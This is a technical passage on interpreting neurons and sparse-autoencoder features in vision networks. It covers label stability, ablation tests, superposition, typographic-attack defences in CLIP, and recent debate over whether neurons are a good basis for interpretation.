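Suppose a neuron fires for bedrooms but not for hospital rooms, because hospital equipment suppresses it. Its top-activating images would show beds, and switching it off would make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms, so the label "bed" would seem correct. But neither test would reveal the suppression. To detect it, a researcher would have to add hospital equipment to a photograph of a bedroom and see whether the activation fell.

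Hesse and colleagues ran a test like this on ImageNet classifiers. For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch 48 pixels wide into a random corner of each. The table shows the average activation afterwards.

| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| From areas that excite the neuron most | 3.88 | 0.25 |
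| From areas that excite the neuron least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least exciting patches significantly affected all 512 neurons in VGG-19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. Some of these neurons seem to help tell similar classes apart. In one example, features of the Leonberger, a dog breed, suppressed a neuron important for recognizing Border collies.

Almost every neuron fits the definition, which is not very surprising. Any neuron with negative weights is likely to have some patch that lowers its activation, and Hesse and colleagues chose the patches because they did this. The VGG-19 figures also seem to have been measured before negative values are replaced with zero, so part of the drop may never reach the later layers.

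Their test of the network's answers is more informative. In each correctly classified image, they found the neuron that mattered most to the answer and pasted in eight of the patches that excited it least. This changed 84% of the answers, while random patches changed 8%. But a patch can also change the answer by adding evidence for another class. When the researchers made sure that no neuron's activation rose, the least exciting patches changed 8.2% of the answers and random patches changed 3.5%. Suppression therefore affects the answers, but its effect alone was much smaller in this test.

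In Mu and Andreas's compositional labels, the NOT in a formula such as "water AND NOT blue" means only that the neuron's active areas tend not to overlap with blue ones. It does not show that blue lowers the neuron's activation. Hesse and colleagues found that patches of the excluded concepts lowered activation hardly more than random patches did.

Overlooking absences can matter in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it. They added a penalty during training to stop the network from treating the patch as evidence for "benign". When new photographs had the patches beside malignant lesions instead, the network recognized only 17% of those lesions, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalizing that use of the patch as well raised this to 43%. The same problem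 could affect attempts to remove artefact neurons by label, since a search for neurons that fire on plasters would miss any that plasters suppress.

### Labels that change with the photographs

A label may also depend on which photographs the researcher used. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) found that CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on how many images they used. These labels are related, but a researcher might predict different ablation results from each.

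Yan and colleagues prove that a label becomes more dependable as the number of images grows. They assume that the concept bank is finite and that the images are independent random samples from the kind of data the researcher cares about. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen concept $\hat{c}$ is almost as good as the best concept in the bank, $c^*$:

$$\text{score}(\hat{c}) \ge \text{score}(c^*) - 2r$$

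Both scores here are the true ones, which the researcher would get from unlimited images. If the score is IoU, calculated over whole images, the margin of error is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where |*C*| is the number of concepts and *n* is the number of images on which the neuron fires, the concept appears, or both. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, δ = 0.05 and *n* = 1,000, the value of 2*r* is about 0.15. That is too large to be useful when 0.04 is enough to pass network dissection. Reducing 2*r* to 0.02 would take about 54,000 such images. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the error in practice may be much smaller.

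The guarantee covers only the concepts in the bank, so adding photographs can't make up for a missing concept. A high score is still a correlation, so it doesn't show which object in the photograph made the neuron fire.

To measure stability, Yan and colleagues draw 100 new collections of images from the original one, each the same size as the original, with some images repeated and others left out. They label the neuron again on each collection and count how often it gets each label. The table gives the average share of runs in which the neuron gets its most common label.

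| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

On ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, network dissection needed an average of about seven labels per neuron to cover 90% of the runs. For CLIP-Dissect on the same network, the check's 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time, because most of the calculation needs to happen only once.

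Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of one. They add the most common labels until the set covers, for example, 95 of the 100 runs. They also give a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. This limit rises with the number of images, but it assumes that the right concept is in the bank and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin. Nobody can confirm either assumption for an ordinary hidden neuron. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same photographs, so the stated probability may be too high.

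A stable label can still be wrong. If every bed in the original photographs has a pillow on it, so does every bed in the resampled collections, and "bed" could be the top label all 100 times for a neuron that responds to pillows. An unstable label is still a useful warning before an ablation. If the set contains "bed", "pillow" and "sofa", the researcher can write down a prediction for each and choose edits for which the predictions differ.

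### Combining the two tests

Editing the image tests whether the concept affects the neuron, and ablation tests whether the neuron affects the answer. A researcher can combine the two by removing the bed from a photograph and then setting the neuron's activation map back to its values on the original photograph. If the probability of "bedroom" recovers, the neuron carries information that the network lost when the bed was removed. The study of speckle in radar images similarly restored neurons to their noise-free values.

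If a researcher runs the two tests separately, there are four possible outcomes. The table applies only if the edits worked, both tests had suitable controls, and the researcher named the affected classes in advance.

| Does removing the concept lower the neuron's activation? | Does ablation harm the predicted classes? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The neuron responds to the concept, and the network uses the neuron for those classes. The label could still be too broad, too narrow or incomplete. |
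| Yes | No | The label describes at least part of what the neuron responds to, but the network doesn't need this neuron for those classes. Later layers may ignore it, or other neurons may be redundant with it. |
| No | Yes | The neuron matters for those classes, but the label is probably wrong. The neuron may respond to something that often appears with the concept, such as pillows on beds. |
| No | No | Neither the label nor the predicted role has support. The neuron may respond to something else and matter for other classes. |

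## Is the single neuron the right thing to label?

A concept need not belong to one neuron. It could also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If *a* is the list of a layer's activations at one position and *d* is a list of weights, the direction's activation is

$$d \cdot a = \sum_k d_k\,a_k$$

A direction in a layer's activation space is a weighted combination of its neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 such directions and infinitely many others, so labelling only the neurons needs some justification.

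### Rotating a layer

The best early evidence for labelling single neurons comes from the 2017 work on network dissection. Bau and colleagues considered two explanations for why single neurons match concepts. The first is that most directions in a layer match some concept, so single neurons are not special. The second is that few directions match a concept, and training tends to align concepts with individual neurons. Most researchers assumed the first, because Christian Szegedy and colleagues had earlier reported no difference between single neurons and random combinations of them.

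To find out, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet. A rotation replaces every neuron with a mixture of neurons but loses no information. For example, suppose a layer has one neuron for beds and one for cars, and we rotate it by 45 degrees:

$$r_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A bed that produced the activations (10, 0) now produces (7.1, −7.1), and a car that produced (0, 10) now produces (7.1, 7.1). The first mixture responds equally to beds and cars, so neither label fits it well. But the next layer could undo the rotation exactly, leaving the network's output the same.

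Rotating the layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. If most directions matched concepts, the number should have stayed about the same, though the concepts might have changed. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer in small steps, and the more they rotated it, the fewer concepts had a detector. Since the rotated layer contains the same information, the loss must come from mixing the neurons.

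This is strong evidence that the neurons in this layer are better to label than random directions. A likely reason is that the network replaces negative totals with zero separately for each neuron, so training affects single neurons differently from mixtures of them. But the experiment can't show that neurons are the best directions to label, because it compared them only with random ones.

### Combining neurons to outline a concept

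Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared neurons with directions chosen to match a concept. They first applied the usual 0.5% cut-off to every neuron in a layer, so that each either fires or doesn't at a given position. For each of 682 Broden concepts, they then learned weights that combine these outputs into an outline. A position belongs to the outline if

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}\big[a_k > T_k\big] > 0$$

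They tested each combination on images they had not used to learn the weights, and compared it with the best single neuron for the concept.

In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combination did at least as well as the neuron for 91.6% of concepts in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. When the task was only to decide whether an image contained the concept, the figure for conv5 was 88.1%. Most of the concepts for which the neuron did better in that task had 20 or fewer training images, too few to learn reliable weights.

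Combinations usually score higher than single neurons, as expected, because a single neuron is one of the combinations the method can choose. The size of the gain is more informative. Average scores for outlining concepts rose two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them. Part of this gain may come from the cut-off, which counts each neuron as active at only 0.5% of positions. This limits a single neuron's score for large concepts, whereas a combination of 16 neurons could cover up to 8% of positions.

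The number of useful neurons depended on the concept and the task. Outlining worked best with about 16 neurons for objects and about eight for materials and parts. Accuracy in deciding whether a concept was present levelled off at about 50 neurons for most kinds of concept, but at about 15 for scenes.

Fong and Vedaldi also looked at ordinary examples, not just the images that activate a neuron most. On many photographs of dogs, the best dog neuron had an IoU of zero, often because its activation never rose above its cut-off. The combination of neurons gave useful outlines for most of the examples they sampled, including poor ones. This supports Gale and colleagues' complaint that neurons miss many instances of the concepts they are supposed to detect.

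Still, the labels on single neurons are not arbitrary. For about 80% of concepts from conv3 onwards, neurons with a higher IoU tended to get larger weights in the combination. So a neuron labelled "dog" is probably one of several useful sources of information about dogs. However, the weights don't show how the network itself uses those neurons, because Fong and Vedaldi learned them from Broden's outlines, not from the network's later layers.

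Some neurons were the best match for several concepts, but that doesn't necessarily make them polysemantic. Neuron 66 in conv5, for instance, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which is one coherent meaning even though it covers several concepts in the bank.

### Superposition in two neurons

The usual example of a polysemantic neuron is one in GoogLeNet that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). SemanticLens's polysemanticity measure can flag such neurons, and multifaceted visualization can show the different things they respond to, but neither explains why a network would learn them.

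The leading explanation has been superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must distinguish cats, cars and birds. The next layer calculates

$$\text{cat} = a_1, \qquad \text{car} = 0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2, \qquad \text{bird} = a_2$$

and chooses the class with the highest score.

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Car score | Bird score |
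|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Car | 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Bird | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The network gets all three answers right with only two neurons. But the concepts interfere with each other, because a cat also raises the car score. A photograph of a cat with a bird would produce the activations (10, 10) and a car score of 14, so the network would classify it as a car. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely appear together.

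Neuron 1 fires most strongly for cats, so a labelling method might label it "cat". Switching it off reduces every score for the cat photograph to zero, as we would expect from the label. But the car photograph now has a car score of 6.4 and a bird score of 8, so the network classifies it as a bird. The ablation harms an unrelated class because the neuron also provided part of the evidence for cars. A researcher who measured only the accuracy on cats would think the label was complete.

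### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store concepts in overlapping directions, labelling them requires finding the directions first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to do this without being told any concepts. It converts a layer's activations *a* into a longer list of features *f*, most of which are zero for any one image, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from them:

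$$f = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the original layer, and the matching entry of *f* is how much of that direction the image contains. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features. Some newer versions replace the second term with a limit on how many features can be active.

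In the two-neuron example, a sparse autoencoder could learn three feature directions, (1, 0) for cats, (0.6, 0.8) for cars and (0, 1) for birds. It could then reconstruct the car photograph's activations, (6, 8), either as 10 units of "car" or as 6 units of "cat" plus 8 of "bird". Both reconstructions are exact, but the first has a smaller penalty, 10λ instead of 14λ. The penalty therefore favours the description that includes a car, which a method that labels single neurons would miss.

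Real layers have no known set of correct features to check the results against. Researchers choose the number of features and the strength of the penalty, and different choices can split or merge concepts. Later layers also might not use a feature that makes reconstruction easier.

### Are the features easier to label?

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on many kinds of vision model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied them to an image encoder (DINOv2), an image generator and a vision-language model, and reported interpretable features.

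*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares autoencoder features with CLIP's original "neurons" in more detail. The researchers trained autoencoders on a large version of CLIP and scored each feature by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that both activated it strongly. A score near 1 means the feature responds to images of much the same thing. The best features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and autoencoder, while the best of the original "neurons" scored 0.01 in every layer tested.

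That gap exaggerates the difference. The original values are rarely zero, so after the researchers rescaled them from 0 to 1, even a typical image had a substantial weight. The score for an original neuron is then close to the average similarity between random images, whatever its top-activating images show. A feature that is zero for most images avoids this problem.

People in a user study nevertheless agreed with the score fairly often. They saw the 16 images that most activated each of two neurons or features and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Their choice matched the score 79.0% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two scores were very different. About 90% of features scored higher than the original neurons even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons, so the improvement doesn't depend on having extra features.

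A bigger problem for the argument against neurons is that the "neurons" in this comparison are entries in CLIP's final output or in the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer block adds its output. They are not the hidden units inside a block, where the network applies a non-linear step to each unit separately. There is less reason to expect an entry in the residual stream to line up with a concept, so the experiment shows little about whether CLIP's hidden units are polysemantic.

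The features also leave out part of the layer's activity. With 20 active features per image, the autoencoder accounted for 66.8% of the variation in the activations. Allowing only one active feature made the features more focused but reduced that share to 31.3%. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that common training measures don't directly test whether features match meaningful concepts. Comparing the features with human annotations, much as network dissection does with neurons, is a better test.

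### Switching features off and turning them up

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a clear set of top-activating images does not prove that a feature has a causal role, any more than it does for a neuron. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested features by ablation in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on the 768-entry residual stream of a smaller CLIP.

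One test used photographs of celebrities, in which hair colour can mislead CLIP about a person's gender. Joseph and colleagues found the features that were more active for blond people and set them to zero. In the best layers, this raised accuracy on the group that CLIP handled worst from 77.78% to 81.11%. Doing the same to the original entries raised it to at most 78.89%. The difference is small. The percentages fit a group of 180 photographs, which would mean that CLIP classified six more photographs correctly with the features method and two more with the original entries. The reported results are also from the best autoencoder for each layer.

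The results were much clearer for typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture and CLIP gives that word as its answer. Joseph and colleagues compared ordinary images with versions that had writing added, and selected 495 features that responded to the writing or had similar directions. Switching them off raised accuracy on three collections of attacked photographs from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points. The researchers chose the features by what activated them, and the ablation had the effect that the label "writing" predicts. This supports the label for the group, but is weaker evidence about any single feature.

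Features can also be amplified. When Joseph and colleagues did this to 12,000 features sampled from a late layer, 1,322 strongly changed which words CLIP matched to an image. The sampled features could raise the probability of about 550 words from a list of 5,000, compared with about 50 for the sampled original entries. But the researchers sampled a quarter of each, so they tested roughly 64 times as many features as entries. Although the features affected more words in total, each original entry affected more on average.

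The 2025 study of larger CLIP models changed the strength of features inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. When the researchers raised a "pencil" feature, LLaVA's love poem about a blank white image gradually became a poem about pencils. When they lowered a "knife" feature, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, although it still described the strawberries beside them.

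They also raised 1,000 features one at a time and asked LLaVA for a one-word description of the white image. The average similarity between LLaVA's word and the images that most activated the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of words and images scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. The features therefore affect the answer in roughly the way their images suggest, at least when they are raised by a large amount.

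### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the original examples of polysemantic neurons. The essay covers both vision and language models, and Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis.

The vision evidence comes from InceptionV1, which most of this literature calls GoogLeNet. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had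 separate neurons for specific kinds.

This directly challenges superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons in this network. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, the smallest networks should have had the strangest mixtures, but they had broader categories instead.

Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata found no later neuron that recovers the car from this combination, although researchers had assumed that later neurons did so. The car score in the example above, with its weights of 0.6 and 0.8, illustrates this kind of recovery. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Cammarata's view that the neuron that responds to cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

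If that explanation is right, a V shape on its own should excite the neuron, and removing the V from a cat's face should reduce its activation. These tests are needed because it is too easy to find something that any two pictures share. Cammarata found that the original architecture still produces messy late layers, so the retraining result does not make every older network easy to interpret.

The result also seems to conflict with the automated test by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which GoogLeNet was the easiest of 835 networks to interpret and more accurate networks tended to score worse. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) attributes the differences between networks in that test mainly to a minority of very unclear neurons, which it links to superposition. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions. Neurons score well on the automated test when their images look alike,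 whereas Cammarata accepts a neuron with varied responses if they are related. Running the test on the retrained networks would help to resolve the disagreement.

Cammarata's best-known figure is that about 90% of "poles" in a language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output, and many neurons in language models have both. A neuron's two poles could each have one main job but different ones, and switching the neuron off would remove both. The convolutional neurons in most of the experiments described here have no negative output, so the figure has no direct equivalent for them.

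*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. It covers only language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron fires on two topics that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

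This measure differs from the usual definition of polysemanticity in vision research, which is based on the images that activate a neuron. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 would still be a poor "cat" detector even if its output had a single clear use. The closest work in vision is by Melander and colleagues, who tested grouping neurons by contribution but did not measure how often one neuron contributes unrelated concepts.

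Other recent evidence about language models is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that hidden units are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of one model and raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, though they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each word, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there is more to explain even if each neuron is clear.

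Vision models could follow the same pattern, but these experiments don't test that. The strongest recent evidence for vision neurons is Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, and it depends heavily on one researcher's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

### Working with a direction instead of a neuron

Of labelling, grouping and testing, labelling changes least when researchers study directions instead of single neurons. A direction has a value at every position, so they can apply a cut-off and calculate its IoU with each concept as they would for a neuron. The main difference is how they found the direction. If they chose it to match "dog", as in Net2Vec, they need to test it on other images, because a good match on the same ones would be unsurprising. Directions from a sparse autoencoder have no labels in advance, but there may be tens of thousands to label.

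Turning a feature up is another way to label it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision-language model a blank white image, raises one feature in its vision encoder and has the language model describe what it sees. Because the image is blank, the description can't include a background that merely appears beside the concept in photographs. However, the description may depend on how far the feature is raised. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a direction in a language model that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. If directions in vision models behave the same way, one label per direction won't be enough.

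Activation maximization for a combination of neurons maximizes $d \cdot a(x)$, whose gradient is the weighted sum of the individual neurons' gradients. The search may increase $d \cdot a(x)$ by strongly exciting only one or two of the neurons. The resulting image then shows what those neurons respond to, which may not be what the combination normally represents.

Ablation changes most, because there are two ways to remove a direction. Researchers can remove everything that points along it. If *d* has length 1, this gives

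$$a' = a - (d \cdot a)\,d$$

Or, with a sparse autoencoder, they can subtract only the amount that the autoencoder assigned to the feature:

$$a' = a - f_j\,d_j$$

Removing everything along a direction and subtracting a feature found by the autoencoder can have very different effects when directions overlap. In the two-neuron example, removing everything along the "cat" direction changes the car photograph from (6, 8) to (0, 8), and the network classifies it as a bird, just as it does when neuron 1 is switched off. But the autoencoder represents that photograph as 10 units of "car" and none of "cat", so subtracting the cat feature leaves it unchanged. The same subtraction removes all the evidence from the cat photograph.

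This is the main reason to ablate features, though it depends on the autoencoder describing each image correctly. Researchers also need to separate the effect of the ablation from that of an imperfect reconstruction. If they replace a layer's activations with a reconstruction that misses a third of the variation, accuracy may fall before they switch off any features. Subtracting the feature from the original activations, as in the formula above, avoids this reconstruction error. For a random control, they should remove other features that change the activations by a similar amount, because removing an equal number of rarely active features might hardly affect the network.
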